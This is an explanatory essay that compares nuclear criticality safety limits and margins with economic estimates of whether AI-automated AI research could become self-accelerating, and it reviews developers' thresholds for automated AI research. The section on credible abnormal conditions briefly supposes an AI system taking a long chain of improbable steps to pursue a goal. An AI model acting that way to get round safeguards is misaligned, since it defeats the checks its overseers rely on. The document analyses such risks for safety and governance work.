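Nuclear engineers also have the advantage of benchmarks, which are experiments where they already know k. An assembly that just sustains a chain reaction without a neutron source has a k of exactly 1, whatever the detector's position or efficiency. A computer program that models the assembly should also give 1, and any difference is the combined error of the program, its nuclear data and the description of the experiment.

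Schlesser describes assemblies that a team from Oak Ridge built at Los Alamos in 1946 by stacking one-inch cubes of a uranium compound among blocks of polyethylene. The calculation methods of the time could not reliably handle such an uneven mixture. About four decades later, KENO, a program that simulates the random paths of neutrons, gave a k of 0.999 for one of these assemblies. Because the same physical laws apply in a factory tank, engineers can use a program that has passed such tests to calculate k for similar equipment before anyone builds it. They include the remaining error in the safety limit.

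Subcritical benchmarks are harder to make because experimenters have to infer k from neutron counts. Atfield, Yue and Zeller (2012), in *Subcritical Reactivity Measurements in ZED-2*, did this by partly draining the moderator from a Canadian research reactor. They used both the change in its power and the count rates at the lower moderator levels to estimate the same quantity in two ways.

Models of AI progress have no equivalent test. Nobody knows of an AI research programme whose feedback was exactly 1, so researchers cannot check a model against a known case before relying on its estimate of 0.8 or 1.2.

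## Attempts to estimate a multiplication factor for AI research

Nobody can measure the feedback in AI research the way physicists measure k, so economists estimate its strength from growth rates and surveys. They estimate how fast algorithms have improved, how much research effort that took and how much AI systems now add to that effort, then combine these into one number to compare with 1. The best-documented attempt, by Cunningham and colleagues, puts the number below 1, but some of the inputs are so uncertain that it could be above 1.

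### The condition for self-sustaining acceleration

Progress speeds up by itself only if the total elasticity of discovery exceeds 1. This elasticity combines the direct effect of past discoveries on new ones with their indirect effect through more capable AI. Nobody can observe either effect directly, so Cunningham and colleagues combine human researchers, AI researchers and computing power for experiments into a single measure of research effort. They assume that extra effort helps discovery equally whether it comes from people or machines, so they can use the record of human research as a guide to AI research.

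The route through AI then has three steps: from efficiency to capability, from capability to research effort, and from effort to discovery. If d is the direct elasticity and e is the elasticity of discovery with respect to effort, the condition is

d + e × (response of effort to capability) × (response of capability to efficiency) > 1

Subtracting d from both sides and dividing by 1 − d gives

e/(1 − d) × (response of effort to capability) × (response of capability to efficiency) > 1

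This works as long as d is below 1, as it is in the industries economists have studied. The return to research, e/(1 − d), measures what extra effort achieves relative to how quickly ideas get harder to find.

Two growth rates are enough to calculate the return to research. While algorithmic efficiency grows at a steady percentage rate, the boost from rising effort [e × the growth rate of effort] must exactly offset the drag from harder ideas [(1 − d) × the growth rate of efficiency]. The return therefore equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort, with no need for separate estimates of e and d. An experimenter with a neutron detector similarly avoids two unknowns by dividing one count by another.

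The product of the three terms is an AI multiplication factor. It always falls on the same side of 1 as the total elasticity, but the two numbers differ. If d were 0.4, for example, a product of 0.5 would mean a total elasticity of 0.7.

### The calibration

Cunningham and colleagues calculate the return to research using an estimate by Ho and colleagues (2024) that algorithmic efficiency tripled every year. Research effort also roughly tripled each year, since staff at the leading laboratories grew two- to threefold and the stock of AI chips grew about 3.3-fold. Treating the growth rates of efficiency and effort as equal gives a return of 1.

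They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a score that the research group Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks. Across models, the score rises by about 6.5 points when training compute rises by a factor of 2.7 (the base of natural logarithms), or about 4.5 points per doubling. They assume that doubling algorithmic efficiency raises capability as much as doubling compute, so they also use 6.5 points for each 2.7-fold gain in efficiency.

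With values of 1 and 6.5, the response of research effort to capability must exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra ECI point must add about 15 per cent to research effort. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching to the newer model made its research about 15 per cent more productive.

There is almost no direct evidence for this response. Cunningham and colleagues fall back on a survey in which Anthropic's engineers reported that using Claude made them about four times as productive. They take February 2025 as the starting point, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its coding tool Claude Code, and when studies had not clearly shown that AI helped engineers at all. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The natural logarithm of 4 is about 1.39, and dividing it by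 16 gives 0.087, or about 9 per cent per point. The paper compares this 9 per cent with the required 15 and stops there, but the full product is easy to calculate:

1 × 0.087 × 6.5 ≈ 0.56

On these figures, a doubling of algorithmic efficiency adds 4.5 ECI points. Those points raise research effort by about 48 per cent, which in time raises efficiency by the same percentage, a little over half a doubling. To produce another full doubling, engineers would have had to become nearly twelve times as productive over the same 16 points.

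### Doubts about the fourfold figure

The fourfold gain is the engineers' own estimate, and Cunningham and colleagues think it is very likely too high. Technical workers METR surveyed in 2026 reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but more code does not necessarily mean more research.

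Even an accurate figure for engineers would overstate the effect on research as a whole, which also needs computing power. One estimate in the paper is that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models. If research effort depends on labour to the same degree, making the staff four times as productive multiplies effort by only about 1.6, and the product falls to 0.19.

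The result could also be too low. Becker and colleagues found in 2025 that AI made engineers less productive, so the starting point may have been a loss in productivity. If engineers with AI began at 0.8 times their unaided productivity, reaching four times would be a fivefold improvement, and the product would be 0.65.

Averaging over 16 points could also hide a recent rise. If productivity doubled over the first 12 points and doubled again over the last 4, the average would still be 9 per cent per point, but the last 4 points alone would give a product of 1.1. Cunningham and colleagues expect the response to be increasing. They note that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped research much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

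### How far the result moves

Their paper lists other estimates for several of the inputs. The table below shows the product when those estimates replace the original ones and everything else stays the same. These products were calculated from the paper's figures and do not appear in it.

| Inputs | Product |
|---|---|
| Original figures (fourfold productivity gain, threefold algorithmic progress a year) | 0.56 |
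| Productivity gain of 2 times | 0.28 |
| Productivity gain of 1.4 times | 0.14 |
| Algorithmic progress of 1.5 to 2.5 times a year | 0.21 to 0.47 |
| Algorithmic progress of 3.5 times a year | 0.64 |
| Algorithmic progress of 10 times a year | 1.2 |
| Algorithmic progress of 10 times a year and productivity gain of 1.4 to 2 times | 0.29 to 0.59 |

The threefold estimate covers only pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a large body of text. The estimates of 3.5 and 10 times a year both cover the whole process of building a model, but one gives a product below 1 and the other a product above 1.

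The figure of 1.2 is probably too high even if tenfold progress is right, because the inputs depend on each other. Training compute has grown about 4.5-fold a year. If algorithms contributed more to the past rise in capability than the original calculation assumes, each doubling of efficiency must have contributed less. Holding the implied rise in the ECI constant lowers the 6.5 to about 4.4 and the product to 0.8.

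The lowest estimates of algorithmic progress come from Gundlach and colleagues (2025), who found that algorithms had improved faster for large models than for small ones. Many past improvements may therefore have helped only because computing power was growing too. If so, better algorithms might add less and less to capability at a laboratory with a fixed number of chips, which would weaken the feedback loop. But as Cunningham and colleagues point out, researchers may have concentrated on algorithms for large models because they expected more computing power, and they might discover different algorithms if the supply stopped growing.

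### What laboratories could publish

AI companies could reduce this uncertainty by publishing how they divide their research spending. A company that spends efficiently moves money between inputs until an extra dollar brings the same gain on any of them, so the share it spends on an input indicates how strongly research effort responds to that input.

On this reasoning, the response of effort to capability is the share of research spending that goes to running AI researchers, multiplied by the value of a better model relative to more copies of the current one. Existing estimates put this relative value at 0.15 to 0.3 per ECI point. To reach the required response of 0.15, a laboratory would have to spend at least half its research budget on running AI systems. If it spent a tenth, the AI multiplication factor would be only 0.1 to 0.2.

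No data are available on AI labour's share of total research effort. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute devoted to internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months, but the significance of this growth depends on the starting level. The share could have risen from 0.01 to 1 per cent, or from 0.5 to 50 per cent. Rapid growth in AI labour's share also complicates estimates of the return to research, because total effort then grows faster.

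Cunningham and colleagues also ask for the training compute of models released since 2024, staff numbers that separate researchers from other employees, and the proportion of technical advances that came from AI. The best evidence on how effort responds to capability would be a randomised trial measuring the effect of extra capability on productivity. Some developers publish indices of research automation, but these cannot replace such a trial because they measure how much of the work AI does, not how much faster the research goes.

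### If AI did all the research

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, assume that AI has already replaced human researchers, which avoids the uncertain question of how much research effort rises with AI capability. They hold hardware fixed and define a doubling of software as a doubling of AI's research output. Each doubling of software therefore doubles research effort by definition, and they only need to estimate the return to research.

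In the simplest example, one AI system writes one research paper a month, and it takes two papers to double the efficiency of AI software. The same hardware can then run two such systems. If the next doubling takes 6 papers and the one after that 18, the three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows down. If each doubling takes only 1.5 times as many papers as the last, they take 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months, and progress speeds up. The dividing line is where each doubling takes exactly twice as many papers as the one before.

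They call the return r and define it as the number of times software doubles when the total research ever done on it doubles. Their main evidence is an analysis by Epoch AI of image recognition, where training efficiency doubled about every nine months between 2012 and 2022. Epoch AI compared this with the growth in the number of authors in the field and estimated r at 1.4, with a 90 per cent range of 0.8 to 2.4. The number of authors is a crude measure of effort. Training efficiency is also only indirectly relevant, because the number of AI researchers that a set of chips can support depends on how efficiently the chips run trained models.

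Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, lists published values for other fields: 0.83 for computer chess, 1.2 and 1.26 for computer vision, and 1.89 for language models. Only the language-model estimate has a range entirely above 1, from 1.07 to 3.21. The estimates are not all independent. The vision figure of 1.2 comes from Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, who rely heavily on the same work by Besiroglu and colleagues as Eth and Davidson do.

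These values look much higher than 0.56 but aren't directly comparable to it, because they describe AI that does all the research, whereas 0.56 describes AI that helps people do it. Cunningham and colleagues put the return to research itself at 1, which is close to most of the values on the list.

Tadepalli doubts the assumption that enough copies of a modest AI researcher can replace an excellent one. If it were true, some number of first-year computer science students could together do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli's own model therefore separates progress in efficiency, which is how much research a chip supplies on tasks that AI can already do, from progress in capability, which is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all.

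In this model, self-sustaining acceleration requires a return above 1 on both efficiency and capability. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people delay everything else. Capability gains alone spread the same chips over more and more tasks without increasing the supply of AI labour.

Tadepalli estimates the return for efficiency by dividing its growth rate of 0.92 a year by the growth rate of research staff, 0.86, which gives 1.07, with a 95 per cent range of 0.45 to 2.52. For capability, he uses METR's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes on tasks that a model completes half the time. From the spread of task lengths in METR's tests, he calculates that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60 per cent of the remaining human work. His central estimate for the capability return is 3.45, with a range of 0.60 to 8.22. This estimate depends on the assumption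 that AI research tasks have a similar spread of lengths to the 96 tasks in METR's collection.

He then ran 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn at random from plausible ranges, and both returns exceeded 1 in 49 per cent of them. He warns against reading this as a probability, because he chose the ranges to span the published evidence. The result depended mostly on how fast efficiency improves. Both returns exceeded 1 in 85 per cent of the simulations in the fastest fifth, but in none of those in the slowest fifth. At his central estimate, a policymaker could prevent self-sustaining acceleration by lowering the efficiency return by about 6 per cent, but the uncertainty in that return is many times larger.

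### Computing power for experiments

Tadepalli's model leaves out the computing power researchers use for experiments. If a laboratory had a thousand times as many AI researchers, most of them might be waiting for experiments to finish. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure how far extra labour can make up for limited computing power.

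They estimated the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. Above 1, researchers can compensate for a shortage of chips, perhaps by choosing experiments more carefully or running them at a smaller scale. Below 1, the supply of chips limits how far research effort can rise. Suppose labour and computing power start out equally important, and labour increases 100-fold while computing power stays the same. With an elasticity of 2.58, research effort rises about 35-fold. With an elasticity of 0.5, it almost doubles, and adding more labour could never take it beyond double.

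If the elasticity is below 1, an explosion is possible only if past discoveries alone make new ones come faster and faster. Whitfill and Wu find this fairly implausible, since a fixed human staff could then set one off without AI.

The data consist of 27 yearly records from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over that period, computing power became much cheaper relative to staff, and the companies used far more of it per employee. If computing power itself is what matters, this suggests that it substitutes easily for labour, with an estimated elasticity of substitution of 2.58.

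But leading models also became much larger, and researchers may need to test ideas at close to full size. Whitfill and Wu therefore made a second estimate based on the number of near-full-size experiments a company could afford. The cost of one such experiment rose faster than wages, and they estimated an elasticity of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

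The evidence is too weak to choose between the two estimates. Whitfill and Wu had no record of how research computing changed over time, so they assumed that every company always used one third as much computing power for research as for training. This assumption keeps the number of near-full-size experiments constant, and they warn that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. The one-third ratio comes from a news report about OpenAI in 2024. It is hard to reconcile with an estimate cited by Cunningham and colleagues that 90 per cent of OpenAI's research and development computing that year went on experiments and 10 per cent on final training runs.

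### What it means to be above 1

Below a multiplication factor of 1, AI progress continues but does not speed up by itself, whereas a nuclear chain reaction dies out. If outside inputs are growing, the feedback loop still amplifies their effect. In the equations of Cunningham and colleagues, if the research staff grows at a steady rate and the AI multiplication factor stays constant, algorithmic efficiency eventually grows 1/(1 − factor) times as fast as it would without help from AI. The same formula describes subcritical multiplication in a nuclear assembly. A factor of 0.56 would eventually make progress 2.3 times as fast, and a factor of 0.9 would make it 10 times as fast.

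The research itself also changes the AI factor. Burtsev shows how this could happen in his model of a single developer (he also models laboratories that learn from one another). His reproduction number is the ratio of feedback strength to how much harder research becomes. Feedback strength is the gain in research productivity that a more capable system could bring, multiplied by the fraction of that gain that reaches the next system.

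In one of Burtsev's scenarios, the ratio starts at 0.75, rises to a peak of about 1.06 as more of the potential gain is realised, and falls again as improvements become harder to find. By his formula, it is above 1 only between about 11 and 30 per cent of the way to the model's capability limit. He places artificial general intelligence (AGI) halfway to that limit, so the ratio is back below 1 well before AGI arrives. Feedback still brings AGI forward from 24 years after the start to about 13. A laboratory that averaged its records over the whole period could miss the time spent above 1. The scenario does not show whether any real laboratory is close to the threshold, because Burtsev had no direct estimates for his values.

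People's reactions could change the factor too. Eth and Davidson suggest that societies might restrict AI research when it seemed to be running away and relax the restrictions when it seemed too slow, which could hold the return near 1. They compare this with the COVID pandemic, when many countries kept the virus's reproduction number close to 1 for long periods by tightening restrictions as cases rose and relaxing them as cases fell.

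Eth and Davidson also consider a case where AI has taken over all research but r is 0.7, below 1. Software takes a month to double the first time, and the next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. AI software still improves about 30-fold in under a year. They think this is roughly comparable to the current yearly improvement from software, hardware and spending combined, and it would start from systems that were already extremely capable.

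In Burtsev's weakest feedback scenario, the ratio never rises above about 0.18. AGI arrives after about 21 years instead of 24, and artificial superintelligence, which he places four fifths of the way to the capability limit, arrives after 74 years instead of 96.

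## How nuclear plants set a subcritical limit and its margin

Engineers know k far better than economists know the AI multiplication factor, estimates of which range from about 0.14 to 1.2 depending on the inputs. A good computer program usually gets within a few per cent of the true k. That error matters near the threshold, because a tank with a calculated k of 0.98 might really be at 1. Plants therefore set an upper subcritical limit, the highest calculated k they will accept. They start from 1, subtract an allowance for known errors, and then subtract a further margin for errors nobody has found.

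In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses the plants that enrich uranium and make reactor fuel. Its rules require every process to stay subcritical "under normal and credible abnormal conditions", by a margin the NRC has approved.

### Deciding what could go wrong

A plant first lists the conditions its equipment might face. NRC's draft guidance, *Nuclear Criticality Safety Performance Requirements and Double Contingency Principle*, defines normal conditions as those that can occur without any safeguard failing. Abnormal conditions include external events such as floods, departures from the intended process, and safeguard failures.

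The plant may leave out an abnormal condition only if it is not credible. An external event is not credible if it would happen less than once in a million years. A process fault is not credible if physical laws make it impossible or extremely unlikely, or if it would take many unlikely human actions "for which there is no reason or motive".

That last exemption makes sense for plant workers, who have nothing to gain from moving solution into the wrong tank through a dozen improbable steps. It would be a poor reason to dismiss something an AI system might do, because a system pursuing a goal could have a motive for a long series of steps that would be very unlikely to happen by accident.

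Engineers then calculate k for the most dangerous version of each condition. They may assume that a solution is at its most reactive concentration, that steel walls absorb no neutrons, and that a close-fitting reflector at least an inch thick surrounds the equipment. These assumptions usually raise the calculated k by at least several per cent, according to NRC's *Notice of Availability of Interim Staff Guidance Documents For Fuel Cycle Facilities* (2006), which contains the agency's main guidance on margins.

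Fuel storage at power reactors shows this pessimism. Many storage pools contain dissolved boron, which absorbs neutrons. As the NRC explained in the Federal Register (2006), diluting the boron with fresh water could cause an accidental chain reaction, so 10 CFR 50.68 requires the pools to stay subcritical even with no boron in the water. According to the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, the rule requires operators to calculate k for new fuel as if the racks held the most reactive fuel and were flooded with plain water. An operator who meets these and the rule's other requirements does not need a monitoring system to detect a criticality accident. For pressurized-water reactors, a common type, NRC staff guidance allows partial credit for the boron, but the rule still requires the pool to be subcritical without it.

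A fuel plant generally cannot satisfy the NRC by shielding a tank that might go critical, even if the shielding would protect everyone nearby, because the agency separately requires plants to prevent the accident itself. The physicist Hugh Paxton took a broader view in an essay that Schlesser reprints, defining criticality safety as protection against the consequences of a chain reaction. He knew of at least two cases in which shielding had cost less than running an unshielded process under tighter restrictions.

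### Subtracting the known errors

Engineers first run the computer program on benchmark experiments, where the true k is 1. The bias is the average of the calculated values minus the true value. If a program gives 0.99 for assemblies that were exactly critical, its bias is −0.01, and a tank for which it calculates 0.99 may well be critical too.

Nobody knows the bias exactly. The benchmark experiments have measurement errors of their own, there are only so many of them, and the program does better on some than on others. Engineers therefore subtract an allowance for the uncertainty in the bias as well as the bias itself. Finally, they subtract the administrative margin for unknown errors. With round figures chosen for illustration, the limit is

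1 − 0.01 (bias) − 0.01 (uncertainty in the bias) − 0.05 (administrative margin) = 0.93

Each calculation also has uncertainty. Programs such as KENO simulate only a limited number of neutrons, so their answers vary slightly from run to run, as opinion polls do. NRC's *Guide for Validation of Nuclear Criticality Safety Calculational Methodology* (2001) accounts for this by adding two standard deviations to the calculated k before comparing it with the limit. In the invented example below, one standard deviation is 0.002.

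| Condition of the tank | Calculated k | With two standard deviations added | Below 0.93? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal operation | 0.780 | 0.784 | Yes |
| Water floods the room | 0.860 | 0.864 | Yes |
| Solution reaches its most reactive concentration | 0.910 | 0.914 | Yes |
| Someone leaves a drum of solution against the tank | 0.928 | 0.932 | No |

The plant could not use this tank as it stands, even though the tank would be well below critical under normal conditions and the calculated k is under 0.93 in all four cases. The plant might put a fixed barrier around the tank to keep drums away, then repeat the calculation with the drum at the barrier.

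A program can also err in the other direction and give, say, 1.01 for a critical assembly. It would then overstate the danger, and a plant might want to raise its limit to compensate. The NRC does not allow this. Engineers treat a positive bias as zero because the plant would otherwise be relying on an error it did not understand.

### A limit from 25 experiments

The 2001 guide includes a longer example, based on 25 critical experiments with different ratios of hydrogen to uranium. The calculated values of k ranged from 0.985 to 1.013 and averaged 0.9998, so the program appears to have almost no bias.

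The scatter of the results affects the limit more than their average does. The standard deviation, including the uncertainties of the individual results, is 0.0106. Multiplying this by 2.292, the guide's factor for a sample of 25, and subtracting the product from the average gives 0.976. An engineer can then be 95 per cent confident that the program would give at least 0.976 for 95 per cent of critical systems of this kind. The guide then subtracts a margin of 0.02 for unknown errors and another 0.03 because the equipment in the example differs from the experiments, which gives a final limit of 0.926.

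This method requires the results to follow a bell curve, and the 25 results barely pass the test for this, scoring 0.9182 against a pass mark of 0.918. With a slightly different average in the same test, they score 0.9177 and fail. The guide's method for results that fail starts from the lowest one, 0.985, and subtracts its uncertainty and an extra 0.02 for the small sample. Subtracting the same two margins then gives a limit of 0.910. A tank at 0.92, including its own uncertainty, would pass under the first method but fail under the second.

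A straight line through the results also falls from about 1.006 for the experiments with the least hydrogen to 0.982 for those with the most. The program therefore overestimates k slightly for concentrated material and underestimates it by almost 0.02 for dilute material. The average is near-perfect because these errors nearly cancel. A method that follows the trend, with a margin of 0.02, sets the limit at 0.956 at the concentrated end and 0.932 at the dilute end.

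NRC reviewers look closely at whether a plant's benchmark experiments resemble its equipment in materials, shapes and neutron speeds. They become suspicious if the plant discards more than 1 or 2 per cent of its results as outliers. If the equipment lies more than 10 per cent outside the range of the experiments, the plant should add experiments. The validation applies only to the program, data and computer that the plant tested. The NRC guide also recommends that everyone at a site use the same value for Avogadro's number, the constant that converts grams of a substance into numbers of atoms.

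A laboratory cannot apply this procedure to models of AI progress, because there are no benchmarks to check them against. If it treated the full spread of current estimates as its uncertainty and subtracted that from 1, the limit would be below zero.

### The margin for errors nobody has found

The administrative margin covers errors in the calculation of k that are unidentified or hard to quantify. The nuclear industry has also called it the "arbitrary margin", which is somewhat fair, since until 2006 there was almost no guidance on how large it should be, and the NRC had approved quite different values for different plants.

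The NRC guidance sets a minimum margin of 0.02 for two reasons. Physicists do not generally know nuclear cross sections, which express how likely a neutron is to interact with a given nucleus, to better than 1 or 2 per cent. Programs have also contained errors that changed k by about the same amount and went unnoticed for some time, such as one in how a version of KENO handled certain shapes.

The usual value, 0.05, does not come from a formula. NRC staff had generally accepted it at plants handling low-enriched uranium, and the 2006 guidance continued the practice on three conditions: the plant has tested its program properly, there are enough similar experiments, and the process involves no unfamiliar materials or technology. Probably the best argument for 0.05 is that it is well above the errors of 1 or 2 per cent found so far.

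Some companies calculated the limit by two statistical methods, one of which explicitly included the margin, and argued that the margin was large enough if that method gave the lower limit. NRC staff rejected the argument. Both methods measure the scatter in the same set of experimental results, so neither can detect an error that does not show up in those results.

A plant can get approval for a margin below 0.05 if it has other grounds for confidence. Finished fuel assemblies, the bundles of rods that go into a reactor, are the clearest case. Their shape and composition are fixed, inspectors check them, and experimenters have tested nearly identical bundles in water. The NRC may also accept a smaller margin for abnormal conditions than for normal ones, since an error in k could matter only if the plant were already in an unlikely state.

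Pessimistic assumptions can also make up for a smaller margin. If a plant's assumptions overstate k by 0.03 and its administrative margin is 0.05, the true k is at least 0.08 below the expected critical value. A plant whose assumptions overstate k by 0.05 gets the same protection from a margin of 0.03. But the second plant has to show that its pessimism goes beyond ordinary variations in the process, and commit to maintaining that pessimism for the life of the facility.

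Highly enriched uranium tends to respond more strongly to small changes, and the NRC has approved larger margins than usual in licences for plants that handle it. On a page about fuel enriched above 5 per cent, the NRC also recommends larger margins where few benchmark experiments exist.

A larger margin can cost a plant money by reducing how much material it stores or processes. By 2006, companies were asking for smaller margins while faster computers let them replace pessimistic models with realistic ones. NRC staff cited the simultaneous reduction in both sources of protection as a reason to demand better justification. The guidance is now an appendix to the NRC's standard plan for reviewing licence applications.

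Plants allow for process upsets, such as workers overfilling a tank or a pump running too long, in the list of abnormal conditions, and often by setting operating limits some way below the safety limits. The administrative margin does not cover them. The 2001 guide was less clear about this, stating that the margin was not meant for process upsets but also that its size should depend on how well the plant could control the process. The 2006 guidance dropped the second idea.

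### Limits on mass, size and concentration

Many jobs don't need a new calculation of k, because the NRC also accepts limits from standards it has endorsed. One such standard, ANSI/ANS-8.1 from the American Nuclear Society, lists maximum masses, cylinder diameters and concentrations for common fissile materials. These are single-parameter limits, which means that, within stated conditions, a plant that respects one of them stays subcritical even if the material's other properties change.

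For example, the smallest critical mass of uranium-235 in a water solution surrounded by water is about 800 grams. If a plant limits each location to, say, 360 grams, the material will stay subcritical however workers dilute it and whatever container they pour it into. Even if someone adds a second batch by mistake, the total is 720 grams, still below the critical mass. To apply the limit, workers need only a reliable way to measure the mass.

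The limit for uranium metal is many times higher. Even with a good reflector, the critical mass of highly enriched metal is about 25 kilograms, some thirty times the 800-gram minimum for a solution. Water spreads the uranium out, which raises the critical mass, but it also slows the neutrons, which lowers the critical mass by more. At 50 grams per litre, the 800 grams fill a ball about 31 centimetres across, while 25 kilograms of metal would fit in one about 14 centimetres across.

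A plant may use the higher limit only where the material will remain solid metal. A 10-kilogram piece can be safely subcritical on a shelf, but if workers dissolve it in a single large tank, the tank holds more than twelve times the minimum critical mass for a solution. Where a plant cannot rule out mixing with water, it has to use the limit for solutions.

Concentration limits are convenient for large volumes. A plant that keeps its solution below about 11 grams of uranium-235 per litre does not have to limit the tank's dimensions or the total mass, but it must prevent evaporation and chemical changes that would make the uranium settle.

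An operator can follow a single-parameter limit without doing a calculation because someone else has already found the critical value under the worst combination of the other properties. An AI developer could cap one input, such as the computing power it gives to AI research agents, and easily check compliance. But nobody has found the critical value for that input, so the developer could not tell whether its cap was 45 per cent of that value or 450 per cent.

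The early plutonium industry faced a milder form of this problem. Paxton recalls in another essay in Schlesser that engineers designed the wartime plants before there was enough enriched uranium or plutonium for critical experiments. The generous design of the fuel-processing plant at Hanford, in Washington State, let its operators run it conservatively until they had the data to set realistic limits. They did know which properties affected criticality and in which direction, and they could expect the experiments soon.

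### Narrow vessels and written rules

A limit on a vessel's width works by letting more neutrons leak out. Suppose a plant pours the 16 litres of solution that would be critical as a sphere into a pipe 10 centimetres wide. The liquid stands about two metres high and has more than twice the sphere's surface area, so many more neutrons escape.

Making the pipe longer hardly changes this, because all the solution in a narrow pipe is close to a wall. The two-metre pipe has 0.41 square centimetres of surface for each cubic centimetre of solution, and a pipe ten times as long has 0.40. If the same volumes formed balls, the ratio would fall from 0.19 to 0.09. A pipe narrow enough for leakage to keep k below 1 will not go critical at any length, even if it contains many times the minimum critical mass.

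US rules for new facilities favour this kind of control. NRC staff prefer passive equipment, such as a narrow tank, to active equipment, such as a valve triggered to close by a detector. They prefer either to an administrative control, such as a written rule that workers weigh each batch. Where practicable, designers should control geometry before other properties.

A narrow tank depends on fewer things than a batch-size rule or an automatic valve does. The rule works only if a worker reads the scale correctly, records the result and remembers what is already in the tank, every time, for decades. The valve needs power, maintenance and a working detector. The narrow tank only has to keep its shape and hold its contents. The material still has to be in the right tank, which is why plants also have to consider leaks into pails and transfers into wider vessels.

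Narrow tanks are expensive and awkward for large volumes, so plants still use written rules for some jobs. For those jobs, Paxton advised making the correct way of working convenient and the wrong way inconvenient. He thought inflexible rules made operations clumsy and that workers would then improvise.

### Interaction between units

Because neighbouring tanks exchange neutrons, plants have to limit the spacing and number of units as well as the contents of each.

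In this example, identical containers each have a k of 0.80 alone, and at a certain spacing, each fission in one container causes an average of 0.04 new fissions in each of its nearest neighbours. Two containers side by side have a combined k of 0.84. In a cube of eight, every container has three nearest neighbours, so k is 0.80 + 3 × 0.04 = 0.92. In larger cubes, the inner containers have six nearest neighbours and the outer ones have fewer. The table gives k for each array as a whole, ignoring neutrons that travel beyond the nearest neighbours. The last column gives k at double the spacing, which cuts the exchange between neighbours to a quarter.

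| Containers | k at the original spacing | k at twice the spacing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 8 | 0.92 | 0.83 |
| 27 | 0.97 | 0.84 |
| 64 | 0.99 | 0.85 |
| 125 | 1.01 | 0.85 |

With an upper limit of 0.93, the plant could store eight containers at the original spacing but not 27. Each container is the same from the first row to the last, so an inspector who checked them one by one would find nothing wrong with the critical array.

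Real arrays are harder to calculate because neutrons also travel between distant units and scatter off walls and floors. In 1947, Los Alamos staff studied the problem by placing the country's entire stock of one type of nuclear weapon component in arrays with various spacings. They surrounded the arrays with a concrete enclosure that came apart for loading and was closed by remote control.

The researchers tried to turn the results into a general rule by treating an array as a single piece of lower-density material. Later experiments at Oak Ridge showed that the rule was wrong, though it had given conservative guidance for storing large numbers of components. The researcher Joe Thomas eventually revised it to match the Oak Ridge results.

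AI laboratories also exchange more than their managers can see, through publications, departing staff and models that others can copy. If each laboratory limited its own feedback, the limits might not hold for the industry as a whole. AI companies have no common manager who could reduce this exchange, as the owner of a nuclear plant can by moving containers apart.

### A margin in k and a margin in kilograms

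NRC staff distinguish the margin of subcriticality, a difference in k, from the margin of safety, a difference in some physical property such as mass, width or water content. They do this because the difference between a calculated k and 1 does not show how easily an accident could happen.

Suppose two tanks both have a k of 0.93. In the first, each extra kilogram of material raises k by 0.01, so it would take 7 kilograms to reach 1. In the second, each extra kilogram raises k by 0.07, so one would be enough. Both tanks have the same margin in k, but the second needs much tighter control of its contents.

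Dry uranium oxide powder can have a k far below 1 but become critical if water is added. Natural uranium in ordinary water may have a k close to 1, but its k can never exceed 1, whatever the amount. Operators who judged risk by k alone would wrongly treat the natural uranium as more dangerous than the powder.

Under the guidance, reviewers use the margin in k to judge whether a calculation is trustworthy, and they assess the safety of the process in the rest of the licence review. A plant also needs a margin in physical conditions, such as mass or water content. It can convert one margin into the other by changing those conditions in its model and recalculating k.

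An AI laboratory would find that conversion much harder. To convert the gap between 0.56 and 1 into a number of new models, it would have to know how much each new model speeds up research, which is the least certain number in the estimate.

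## Limits AI developers have set on automated AI research

AI developers have set limits on automated research without knowing the AI multiplication factor. They define these limits by what a dangerous AI system could do, or by how fast progress would have to become, instead of by a number like k. Anthropic published the first policy of this kind in September 2023. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a commentary by the AI governance research group GovAI, 11 other companies have published similar policies, and lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have built on these policies.

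### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels for AI self-improvement. OpenAI (2026) said in May that the framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks.

A model reaches the High level when it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with the help they had in 2024. OpenAI must then protect the model with stronger security controls. It expects to have made significant progress by then on the larger safety and security investments that the Critical level would require.

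OpenAI's Critical level stands for fully automated AI research. A model can reach it by being a "superhuman research-scientist agent" or by enabling OpenAI to produce a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and to keep this up for several months. OpenAI's example is the step from o1 to o3, two of its reasoning models, shortened to four weeks. At the Critical level, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard.

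OpenAI calls the speed test a lagging indicator because it can confirm a speed-up only after it has happened. Under a similar limit, staff at a fuel plant would learn that k had passed 1 only when the radiation alarm went off. If confirmation took three months, OpenAI would complete about three generations in that time, which would have taken about 60 weeks at the 2024 pace.

The agent test could give an earlier warning, but OpenAI would have to decide what counts as "superhuman". The forum post *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* criticises the framework for defining neither this term nor the safeguards needed to end a halt. It adds that outside organisations tested GPT-5.5 for biological and cyber risks but not for self-improvement.

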